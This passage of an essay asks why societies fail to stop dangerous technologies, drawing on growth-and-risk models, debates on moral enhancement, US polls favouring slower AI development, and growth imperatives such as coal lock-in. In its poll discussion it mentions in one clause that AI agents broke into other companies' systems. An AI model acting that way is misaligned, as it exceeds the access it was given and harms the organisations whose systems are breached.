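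Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the paper then adds up the same total by level of technology instead of by year:

total risk = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed) dA

Here A is the level of technology, and 1/speed is the time a society spends at each level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has to pass through a dangerous period that will last 50 years at the present pace of progress, with a hazard rate of 1% a year. The chance of getting through is 61%. Doubling the pace raises it to 78%, and halving the pace lowers it to 37%.

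Trammell and Aschenbrenner state two limits on this result. Speeding up helps only if the later levels are safer. If they aren't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The result also requires every kind of technology to speed up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology advances while protective policies improve on their own schedule, and speeding up only the dangerous technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero.

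This second limit matters most for the question of halting a technology. A government can ban one kind of virus research without choosing stagnation, as long as vaccines and everything else continue to improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more for safety than changing the overall speed of research.

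Some risks also come from making a discovery rather than living with it afterwards. If each dangerous experiment has a fixed chance of ending the world, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never doing them removes it. According to a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in the business newsletter article 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth adds to this kind of risk if crowding experiments together makes each one more dangerous. The safest speed is then above zero but below the highest available.

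The same article concludes that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe" and that continued progress is the only way to escape the risk. That is true of a permanent freeze. But if the background risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause exposes the world to about a 1% risk, which could easily be worth accepting to avoid a larger one.

### The planner in the model

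Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect later levels of technology to be safer. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the consumption. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

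In the 2024 version, a society with technology A can consume at most A, but it consumes only a share x of that and gives up the rest to reduce danger, either by banning risky methods or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is larger than α. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people still consume the same share, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level instead, x falls by half, and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. A society that put enough of its new wealth into safety could therefore become safer even though every new technology was dangerous.

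An earlier draft by Aschenbrenner had already proposed such a curve, and the philosopher David Thorstad considered it the best argument that the present danger is temporary. But according to a *Summary* of Thorstad's work, he objected that the model made risk depend on consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology and still produces the curve, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the objection no longer applies.

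But the curve requires somebody to choose x for the whole society. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this person a planner, and assume that the planner weighs consumption against risk and does whatever is best. They write that faster growth typically raises the risk only if there are "sufficiently extreme policy failures" or if the speed is itself dangerous. People who argue that societies cannot stop are claiming that such failures are normal, so assuming a planner who can act means assuming, without argument, that societies can stop. If there is no such planner and x stays at 1, the hazard in this model keeps rising with technology, and catastrophe becomes certain.

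Rich countries have in some ways become more careful. Clancy lists several signs, including the growing share of income and research that goes to health, and a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States. This is good evidence that wealth makes people want safety, but weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices to prevent extinction. Someone who pays for a heart operation gets most of the benefit, whereas a country that gives up a dangerous technology bears the whole loss and shares the benefit with everyone on Earth.

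### Waiting until the risk is lower

Jones also mentions that safety research might reduce the risk if people waited, a possibility his model omits. A society would then have to decide when to use a technology as well as whether to use it. Waiting is especially valuable when the damage is permanent. According to Jones, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are partly irreversible.

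A simple example with invented numbers shows why. A product brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but there is a one-in-five chance that it also does harm worth 30 a year. A small trial would show within a year whether it is harmful. If the harm ends when people stop using the product, adopting it at once has an expected value of 76, against 72 for waiting, because people would suffer at most one bad year before they stopped. Now suppose that, if the product is harmful, one year of general use causes harm that continues for all ten years, whatever anyone does. Adopting at once is then worth only 40, while waiting is still worth 72. Adopting at once is still better than never using the product, so someone who compared only those two options would wrongly adopt it at once. Once the lasting harm had begun, people would have no reason to stop using the product, because they would lose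 the benefits without reducing the harm.

The case against a long delay is that people die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which here is aging. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose that a person with 40 years left could live another 1,000 if the technology worked. Developing it would increase that person's life expectancy at any risk of death below 96%. Bostrom's models also allow for discounting and for the declining value of extra years, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

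Under many of the assumptions in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. The abstract, as Marginal Revolution (2026) reproduces it, calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When Bostrom posted the paper online, he wrote that he had set aside the question of what would minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would affect the best timing. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he told a critic that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

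Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, discusses Bostrom's paper in an essay on slowing AI development. He calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at risk. He also thinks that the method supports more delay than Bostrom suggests. Let P be the chance that the technology kills everyone if developers launch it now, r the amount by which another year of safety work would reduce that chance, and b the yearly background risk of dying from something else, which a successful launch would remove. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − P. Launching in a year succeeds with probability (1 − b)(1 − P + r). Waiting is therefore better when, approximately,

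r > b × (1 − P)

About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so b is about 0.75% for an average person. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith uses a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

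The formula also implies that waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling quickly enough, so a very high risk is not in itself a reason to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it every five years. The first year of waiting removes about 2.6 percentage points, which easily passes the test, but each later year removes less. Waiting stops being worthwhile for people now alive after about ten years, when the risk is a little over 5%, and for civilisation after about 24 years, when it is below 1%. These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the discounting and the better quality of life that lead Bostrom to favour shorter delays. But the example suggests that much of the disagreement over how long to wait comes from whose deaths people count.

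Carlsmith warns that the world might become more dangerous during a delay, for instance if less advanced AI makes biological weapons easier to build. He also accepts that demanding proof of safety before ending a pause could be a mistake, because the background risk continues during the pause.

Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that this can determine whether a short delay makes AI development safe enough. Its main scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that put the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 75% if development goes at full speed. In the model, a company can first devote all its computing power to safety. Its supply of computing power grows during this delay, so it can then repeat the original development path with a smaller share of it. If safety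 research is about 30% less productive than the group's judgements imply, this reduces the risk to 8% and cuts the value customers get from AI services over five years by 13%. If the research is much less productive than that, a one-year delay, the longest the scenario allows before a rival catches up, can't make development safe enough. The 75% is a worked example, and Gan doesn't claim to have measured any of these figures.

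### Mistakes and reasonable gambles

These calculations make some failures to stop look like clear mistakes. In Jones's rule, g is the growth a society would lose by giving up a technology, so a good substitute brings g close to zero. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, so the rule also applies to technologies that kill people without threatening extinction. Britain's last two decades of asbestos use, when substitutes were available for most purposes, were therefore a mistake on any reasonable value of γ. Nuclear weapons add nothing to growth, so anyone who defends keeping them has to argue that they prevent more deaths than they risk.

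Continuing with a technology is most reasonable when the risk is small, there is no substitute, and the technology saves many lives. By the superforecasters' estimates, most biological research meets these conditions. A society that continues in such a case is showing good judgement, and its decision is not evidence that it was unable to stop.

A country can also have good reason to take a risk that the world as a whole should reject. Suppose everyone in the world is equally rich, and a country with a tenth of the world's people would keep all the growth from a technology that endangers everyone. At 10% growth, its citizens should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year. For the world as a whole, the limit is a tenth of that, because nine-tenths of the people at risk would gain nothing.

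The same problem can arise within a country. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that can veto AI development at some cost to itself. AI might enlarge the economy while reducing the household's share of it. If total consumption rose by 60% and the household's share fell by half, the household would consume 20% less. When people cannot insure against such a loss, a veto can be rational even without a risk of extinction. Full insurance would give them a share of the gains and remove the reason for the veto. A government that refuses to stop the technology may therefore be acting in the interests of its owners but against those of most voters.

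Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have said in interviews that the chance of human extinction from AI is roughly 10% to 25%. In Jones's model with γ = 2, that is higher than the 5% to 7% risk worth taking for wealth alone, but lower than the roughly 30% worth taking if AI also halved the death rate. So by their own estimates, their companies' work could be a reasonable gamble only if they expect it to lengthen lives enormously.

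Even then, they would have to believe that waiting would not help. If the risk is 20%, another year of safety work would need to lower it by only about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. A company could reply that its rivals would use the year to overtake it, leaving the world no safer. That may be true, but then its reason for continuing is fear of rivals rather than the value of growth.

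## Belief in progress, moral psychology and what the public wants

In the formal models of growth and risk, people who care only about consumption and survival stop using a technology once it becomes too dangerous. If real societies keep using one, their members may want something the models leave out. They may assume that new technology is good until proven otherwise. They may care too little about victims who live far away or in the future, or are known only as statistics. Or they may recognise the danger and still vote against any government that asks them to make sacrifices. Each of these explanations, often grouped together as a "lack of political will", needs its own evidence, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

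### The progress narrative

The Consilience Project blames the assumption that new technology is good. Its main complaint is that societies measure progress by a few economic and military figures, so a change that helps one group and harms another looks like progress if nobody measures the harm. It also argues that climate change, the loss of species and the threat of nuclear war all began as side effects of solving other problems.

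Its best example of how the assumption affects decisions is the legal limit on exposure to a chemical. Regulators set these limits partly because an industry wants to sell the chemical, and the rules in effect treat each chemical as safe up to its limit until somebody proves it harmful. But nobody has a test for the combined effect of hundreds of chemicals, each within its own limit, so an official could follow every rule and still permit serious harm.

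That is good evidence of a default in favour of new products, but weaker evidence that a belief in progress caused it. Industry lobbying could produce the same rules in a country where nobody believed in progress. The Consilience Project also makes some doubtful claims. For example, it lists asbestos among the harms that appear quickly, although mesothelioma takes about forty years to develop.

The American public no longer seems to assume that AI is good. In a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (October 2026), 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. 17% called it extremely bad, and only 2% called it "extremely" good. The people who build AI or decide how to regulate it may still assume it is good.

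The main defence of progress is that a growing society also produces the knowledge and wealth that make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner formalise this argument in a model. The philosopher John Harris also makes it, and *The composite redesign of humanity’s nature*, a review of his book, quotes him as calling "science, innovation, and knowledge production, particularly education" our chief hope against mass destruction. Smallpox is a strong example, because a poorer or more ignorant world could not have eradicated it. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization ended it with a vaccination programme that ran from 1967 to 1977.

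In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reply that it is much easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good. They point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but rarely get the chance to save as many. A life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it, so preserving it means maintaining them all. Eradicating smallpox required reaching every country, but someone who released the virus in the world's major airports could kill as many people as eradication saved, and far more quickly.

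They conclude that technological progress probably became harmful on balance around the middle of the last century, when it gave people the means to cause "Ultimate Harm", their term for ending worthwhile life on Earth for ever. They think it will remain harmful until people can handle those means responsibly. But the smallpox example doesn't quite support them. Causing an epidemic may be easier than preventing one, but many thousands of people worked to eradicate smallpox, and nobody has deliberately brought it back. Whether progress makes the world safer therefore depends partly on how many people can do great harm and how many of them want to.

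### *Unfit for the Future*

Persson and Savulescu's book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) argues that humans lack the moral psychology to cope with this situation. Morality evolved in small groups whose members knew one another and whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings. It helped those groups cooperate and compete with their neighbours. People now live in societies of millions, and their technology can affect the whole planet for centuries.

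Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, list the tendencies that they think people inherited:

- People care most about family and friends, less about acquaintances, and very little about strangers.
- One suffering person in front of them can move them as much as a crowd, and far more than a statistic.
- They feel more strongly about events in the near future than about later ones, even when only their own interests are at stake.
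- They feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause.

The victims of climate change are mostly strangers, many of them are not yet born, and each person's contribution is too small to feel like causing harm. Persson and Savulescu think that people can accept in principle that these victims matter equally and still lack the motivation to do much for them.

The book is really about two problems, which need different solutions. Most people care too little, and a few actively want to cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that n people have the means to cause a catastrophe and that each has an independent probability p of doing so in a given year. The probability that at least one of them does is

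P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A treatment that halved each person's chance would lower that only to 39%. Limiting access to a thousand people, with no change in anyone's morals, would lower it to 0.1%. Restricting a technology therefore looks far more promising than improving the whole population as a way to stop the malicious few. But restrictions need political support, which is hard to win when many people care too little.

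Persson and Savulescu doubt that liberal democracies can solve this problem. In a passage that Cook quotes in *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?*, they warn that democracy, as it now works, will probably lead to a global disaster by failing to limit climate change. The resulting shortage of resources could then lead to a war with weapons of mass destruction. Political leaders could in theory impose the necessary sacrifices, but voters choose the leaders. Persson and Savulescu propose changing the voters, though Crompton (2014), in a review that shares the title of their book, *Unfit for the Future*, reads them as moving from democracy's failure towards dictatorship, which could make large changes quickly.

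They call this proposal moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic modification or other biological methods to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Their examples include oxytocin, a hormone that may increase trust, and a class of antidepressants that can make people less likely to reject unfair offers. They admit that nobody has found a method with precise enough effects and that perhaps nobody ever will. They make what they call a "cautious" claim that biological methods will probably be necessary alongside education and better institutions. So they are asking mainly for research, which is much easier to accept than compulsory treatment.

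### Who would give the treatment?

The most important objection here is that moral enhancement requires the motivation it is supposed to supply. Andersson argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* that a worldwide programme would need an institution to run it, and that people with the present moral defects would have to design that institution. If they could be trusted to design it well, they would hardly need the treatment.

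Owen Schaefer replied in the comments that this would rule out moral education too, since imperfect adults run the schools. People may judge well most of the time and fail only occasionally, but catastrophically. If so, they could use their ordinary good judgement to guard against the failures. This seems right as far as it goes, since people who know they drink too much can lock the liquor cabinet while sober.

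But it doesn't explain why a majority would agree to be treated. Voters who refuse to pay more for petrol for the sake of people in 2100 have no obvious reason to take a drug that would make them willing to pay. Each country would also gain by letting others go first, because a more generous population might give more away. Another commenter suggested that employers might prefer to hire police officers, doctors and bankers who had taken the treatment, so people would take it to help their careers. A third pointed out that employers may want loyalty to the firm, and voters may want patriots, which would make the treatment useless or even counterproductive for protecting strangers.

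Stronger moral feelings might not produce agreement. In the same discussion, a commenter observed that India tends to treat climate change as a matter of colonial injustice, while the United States treats it as a pollution problem. If negotiators on both sides cared more about justice, they might find it harder to compromise.

Other critics doubt the treatment would be desirable even if it worked. Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that moral improvement must consist largely of better thinking, and he worries about taking away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that a treated person would act for the same reasons as a good person does now, and that nobody thinks good people lack freedom. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* holds that the treatment would have to cover a whole society to work, and that this would endanger equal relations between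 citizens. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, makes the opposite complaint, that slowing science out of caution could delay discovering the treatment. Persson and Savulescu largely agree, and say they want the research to go faster.

If these psychological tendencies are part of human nature, they are much the same everywhere, so they cannot explain why the Netherlands banned asbestos six years before Britain, or why Japan acted on leaded petrol before the United States. President Ford's officials had the same inherited bias towards the near future as anyone else, yet they paid to vaccinate the country against a pandemic that had not happened. Human psychology may make dangerous technologies harder to stop everywhere, but the differences between countries must come from something else, and institutions are the obvious candidate.

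The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan say much the same, and think that better institutions can make people act as if strangers mattered, whatever they feel about them. Persson and Savulescu reply that voters would still have to elect politicians who proposed such institutions, and that most voters in rich democracies are unlikely to. This is a factual claim, but their article gives no survey evidence for it.

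### Jonas and the worse forecast

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, wanted to change how people decide rather than how they feel. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984, he argued that when forecasts conflict and human survival is at stake, the worse forecast should take precedence. He held that people may take risks with what is theirs, but that nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence, however large the possible gain.

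Jonas's rule conflicts with the formal weighing of growth against risk, which allows a small chance of extinction in return for a large enough benefit. It also requires much less of people than moral enhancement does. An official could follow it without feeling anything for people in the year 2500, just as engineers build a wide margin of safety into a bridge without having to love everyone who will cross it.

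The rule has two serious problems. First, it gives no clear answer when there are forecasts of disaster for both choices, as there often are. A ban on all research with dangerous viruses, for example, might prevent an accident but leave people without a vaccine in a natural pandemic. Second, anyone can invent a worse forecast, so somebody has to decide which ones are credible enough to count. The rule seems most useful for a single technology that could credibly cause extinction and has a fairly safe alternative. A government would still have to adopt the rule, but persuading a legislature to pass a law once is easier than changing a population's character.

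Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, draws on Jonas to argue against Persson and Savulescu. He objects to treating technology as a neutral tool that would be safe if better people used it. The likelihood that someone will use a nuclear weapon, for example, depends partly on the military system around it. Kinder officers might still launch one if they had only a few minutes to respond to a false alarm.

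Coyne also notes that Jonas expected a planned economy to face pressure for new technology too. Central planning needs efficient transport, communications and administration, and Jonas thought these needs would keep driving technical change, though more slowly, even without the Cold War. This is a reason to doubt that a dictatorship would be better at stopping a catastrophic technology, even if it had no voters to fear.

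### What Americans want done about AI

Recent polls on AI allow a direct test of the claim that voters will not accept restraint. The polls below cover only the United States, so they don't measure opinion in China or Europe, although many of the leading AI companies are American.

*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February, found that 63% thought AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports a later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% said the pace of AI's development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The two results are less similar than they look, because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", and 75%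 of those who gave an opinion said "too quickly". The Pew survey shows that most Americans already held this view in February, months before AI agents broke into other companies' systems and company leaders called for a slowdown.

People can say that something is moving too fast without giving anything up, but in three other polls they had to choose between caution and speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covered one by Axios and Harris, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* described the network's own, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covered one by Reuters and Ipsos.

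| Poll | Sample | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | US public | 77%: get AI right, even if progress is slower | 23%: advance rapidly, despite possible errors |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | About 80%: develop carefully to manage risks | About 20%: advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | 73%: develop AI safely and responsibly | 23%: stay ahead of the rest of the world |

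The wording favours caution, since few people will say they are against being safe and responsible. But the majorities are large, and in the last two polls the alternative was national advantage, which politicians often give as the reason for not slowing down. Reuters/Ipsos also asked its respondents more plainly about slowing AI development, and 55% said it would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

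A halt is much less popular. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. They also expected it to lead to medical and scientific discoveries.

People may still support a ban on one kind of AI. In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 Americans about superintelligence on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, a think tank and advocacy organisation. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. This poll is weaker evidence than the others because it is three years old and an advocacy organisation paid for it. Its result is compatible with the CBS result, because someone can want medical AI and chatbots while opposing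 a machine more capable than any human.

The wish to slow down is harder to reconcile with the wish to develop AI faster than China. Some people may not have noticed the conflict. Others may want both countries to slow down while the United States keeps its lead. That position is consistent, but no American government can achieve this alone.

### Whether support survives a price

None of these questions mentioned a sacrifice that respondents would have to make themselves. Support for slowing AI might fall if people heard that it would cost their household $500 a year or delay a cancer treatment by two years. In the AP-NORC poll, for example, most adults rated both minimising environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important goals for AI policy, but the question didn't require them to choose between the two.

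*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), by Andre, Boneva, Chopra and colleagues, reports on interviews with almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. About 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming. A smaller majority, 69%, said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight it.

The same people thought that only 43% of others in their country would agree to pay. This underestimate matters because people are more willing to contribute when they expect others to do so. It could also lead a politician to think that a proposal with 69% support has only 43% and would lose them an election. The pessimism about voters in *Unfit for the Future* could partly be an example of this mistake, and a government that shared that pessimism would never find out that it was wrong.

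It is still easier to tell an interviewer you support a policy than to pay for it. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. The state legislature then created a carbon market without a public vote. When opponents put its repeal on the ballot in 2024, about 62% voted to keep it, despite complaints that it had raised fuel prices. This is only one state, but the way a government puts the question, such as whether to introduce a cost or keep an existing one, may matter about as much as how much people care.

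### From opinion to decision

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but their government has mostly not tried to slow it. One reason is that voters can't easily express this opinion by voting. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Of all respondents, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either major party was better at dealing with it. A politician who ignores voters' concerns about AI loses few votes if those voters believe the other party would do no better.

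Voters also disagree about who should act. In the Fox poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Many people also expect the government to fail, which gives them less reason to press it to act. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May 2026, two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure appropriate use.

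Individual choices don't substitute for political limits on AI. In the ABC poll, half of respondents said AI was good for them personally, though 57% thought it bad for society. Nearly half of voters in the Fox poll used it at least once a month. Using AI while wanting it limited isn't necessarily hypocritical. One person who stops using it loses the benefit and does almost nothing to slow its development, so it makes sense to keep using it while voting for limits on everyone, if a candidate offers them.

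The polls give some support to Persson and Savulescu's view that remote dangers move people less. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The gap could reflect a biased tendency to discount distant and unfamiliar harms, or a reasonable judgement that extinction is less likely. Either way, the nearer dangers give people enough reason to support restraint, even if they don't fear extinction.

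Values are probably still the main obstacle to some kinds of halt. Hardly any Americans want to end AI altogether, so changing the electoral system would not produce a majority for it. Future people cannot vote, so a government that did exactly what its citizens wanted could still neglect them. But majorities already support slowing AI and paying a modest amount to limit warming. The obstacle to these measures is more likely to be how parties, governments and rival countries turn opinion into action. Many Americans would accept a slower pace on AI if China slowed too, but they cannot vote on China's policy.

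## How economies and governments depend on growth

Governments that ignore public support for restraint may feel they have no choice, because their economies would fail without growth. A *growth imperative* is a condition under which people, firms or states must keep growing to avoid serious loss, whether or not they want to. If such imperatives exist, a country that gave up an important technology could lose far more than the goods that technology produces.

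According to the *Working group on growth imperatives* of the VÖÖ, a German association for ecological economics, many researchers think the fixation on growth is mainly a matter of mentality, while others suspect that the structure of the economy requires it. Richters and Siemoneit (2019), in *Growth imperatives*, sort the proposed mechanisms by how strongly they coerce and by whether they affect firms, households or states. The degree of coercion matters because people say an economy "needs" growth both when it would collapse without it and when its members would only be disappointed.

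### Firms and new technology

Suppose a bakery makes loaves for $2.80 and sells them for $3. A rival buys an oven that lowers its cost to $2.30 and cuts its price to $2.70. If the first bakery matches that price, it loses ten cents on every loaf, so it must buy the oven too or eventually close. Without a better oven, the bakeries could compete for decades without growing. *The contested concept of growth imperatives*, a working paper version of the 2019 article, identifies technological innovation as the systematic reason for net investment, which is investment beyond replacing worn-out equipment. Richters and Siemoneit (2017), in *Why Can’t We Stop?*, had already rejected three more familiar explanations: commercial competition, the expectation of profit, and the monetary system.

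But the oven doesn't require the whole economy to grow. If people keep eating the same amount of bread, some bakeries will expand and others will close. Without overall growth, more bakeries would close, since each firm's extra sales would have to come from another firm. That would be hard on owners and workers, but bread production would continue.

Each firm also needs only to keep up with its rivals. When a government bans a technology for all of them, none can use it to undercut the others. American refiners could stop adding lead to petrol in the 1980s without losing customers to a refiner that still added it. But a ban doesn't protect firms from foreign competitors that are still allowed to use the technology.

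### Jobs and debt

The number of jobs in an economy is

jobs = output / (output per hour × hours per job)

If output per hour rises by 2% a year, producing the same total output takes 18% fewer hours of work after ten years. If everyone still works 40 hours a week, 18% of the jobs disappear. If the working week shrinks to 33 hours, the jobs remain, and weekly pay need not fall, because each hour produces more. So full employment requires growth only if hours can't fall. But with shorter hours, employers must train more people for the same work, and many workers would rather have more money than more free time. Industrial countries have shortened the working week before, but they did so while incomes were rising.

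An economy can pay interest on its debts without growing, as long as lenders spend the interest they receive. This contradicts a common argument that the economy has to grow because borrowers must repay more than they borrowed. Suppose firms owe $1,000 at 5% interest and pay their lenders $50 a year. If the lenders spend that $50 on the firms' products, the firms get it back as revenue and can pay it again every year without growing. If the lenders instead lend it out again each year, the debt passes $2,600 after twenty years while revenue stays the same, and eventually somebody defaults. The example supports Richters and Siemoneit's view that the monetary system is not what makes economies depend on growth.

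A simple economy that met both conditions, with hours that fall as productivity rises and lenders who spend what they earn, could go on indefinitely at the same size. Getting there from a growing economy would be harder. A government that wants to keep its debt at a constant share of national income needs a budget surplus, before interest payments, of about

surplus = (r − g) × debt

where r is the interest rate and g the growth rate. With debt equal to a year's national income and an interest rate of 3%, it needs a surplus of 1% of national income if the economy grows by 2%, and 3% if growth stops. The extra 2% would have to come from higher taxes or lower spending.

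Share prices depend on expected growth in the same way. If investors want a return of 7% and expect dividends to grow by 2% a year, they will pay 1/(0.07 − 0.02), or 20 times the annual dividend. If they stop expecting growth, they will pay only about 14 times the dividend, a fall of 29%. A crash of that size could bankrupt banks and cause a depression, even in a country that could have managed well enough without growth after adjusting to it.

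### Pensions, taxes and votes

In a pension system where today's workers pay today's pensioners, the share of wages that workers must contribute is

contribution = (pension / wage) × (pensioners / workers)

Suppose the average pension is half the average wage. With three workers for each pensioner, workers must contribute 16.7% of their wages to fund pensions. If the population ages until there are only two, the contribution rises to 25%. Growth doesn't change this if pensions rise in line with wages. But if the government fixes pensions while wages rise by 2% a year, wages are 49% higher after twenty years, and the contribution is back to 16.8%. Growth has let the government support more pensioners per worker without cutting anyone's pension, but pensioners have fallen behind workers. Without growth, the government would have to raise contributions, cut pensions or make people retire later.

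A growing economy brings in more tax revenue at the same rates, so a government can hire more nurses without taking anything away from anyone. Without growth, every improvement for one group has to come from another. This is probably the main way growth supports political legitimacy, and it gives politicians a good reason to want growth.

It is less clear that governments would fall without growth. Japan's economy has grown very slowly since the early 1990s, yet unemployment has stayed low and elections have gone on as usual. But government debt rose to more than twice annual output, so Japan has partly postponed the choices that slow growth requires. Japan is also only one case, and a rich, fairly equal country may find stagnation easier to bear than most.

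So an economy could probably survive without growth, but only if its government openly made the decisions about hours, taxes and pensions that growth now lets it avoid. Stopping a single technology would require a much smaller adjustment. If the technology contributes 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, giving it up would raise the budget surplus needed in the debt example by 0.2% of national income, while ending all growth would raise it by 2%.

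### How a coal plant defends itself

Some technologies are harder to give up than their contribution to growth would suggest. Gregory Unruh, who described "carbon lock-in" in 2000, attributed this to the way equipment, firms, rules and habits support one another. A coal plant needs mines and railways to supply it and a grid to carry its power. Regulators write rules with such plants in mind, engineers train to run them, and households buy appliances expecting power at any hour. A new technology has to fit this system or replace much of it at once.

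The plant's long life adds to the difficulty. A one-gigawatt plant that runs 60% of the time generates about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 4.7 million tonnes a year, or roughly 190 million tonnes over 40 years. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C. About 800 such plants would emit that much over 40 years.

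Suppose the plant cost $2 billion to build, sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour and spends $30 per megawatt-hour on fuel and running costs. Its owner earns about $158 million a year. If the government orders it to close after ten years, the owner loses thirty years of these earnings, worth about $1.96 billion at a 7% discount rate. That is almost as much as the plant cost, so the owner has reason to spend a lot on lawyers and lobbyists to keep it open.

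Clean power can be cheap enough to prevent new coal plants from being built without being cheap enough to close existing ones. Power from a new coal plant would cost about $59 per megawatt-hour, including construction, so clean power at $40 would persuade a sensible investor not to build. Once the plant exists, closing it can't recover the construction cost and saves the owner only $30 per megawatt-hour, so clean power at $40 would leave it running.

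Competition from clean power would still weaken the owner's position. If it brought the market price down to $40, the plant's remaining earnings would be worth only about $650 million. The government could then buy out the owner for a third of the earlier price, or less than $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. These prices are invented, and they leave out the storage or backup that wind and solar power need. But the example shows why cheap substitutes can make a halt politically possible some time before they would cause one on their own.

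### The record on fossil fuels

Fossil fuels are the clearest current example of a known danger that nobody has stopped. Scientists at Exxon and elsewhere projected global warming decades ago, and at the 2015 Paris talks governments agreed to keep it "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

The Global Carbon Project forecasts fossil carbon dioxide emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions might not fall. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are projected to reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

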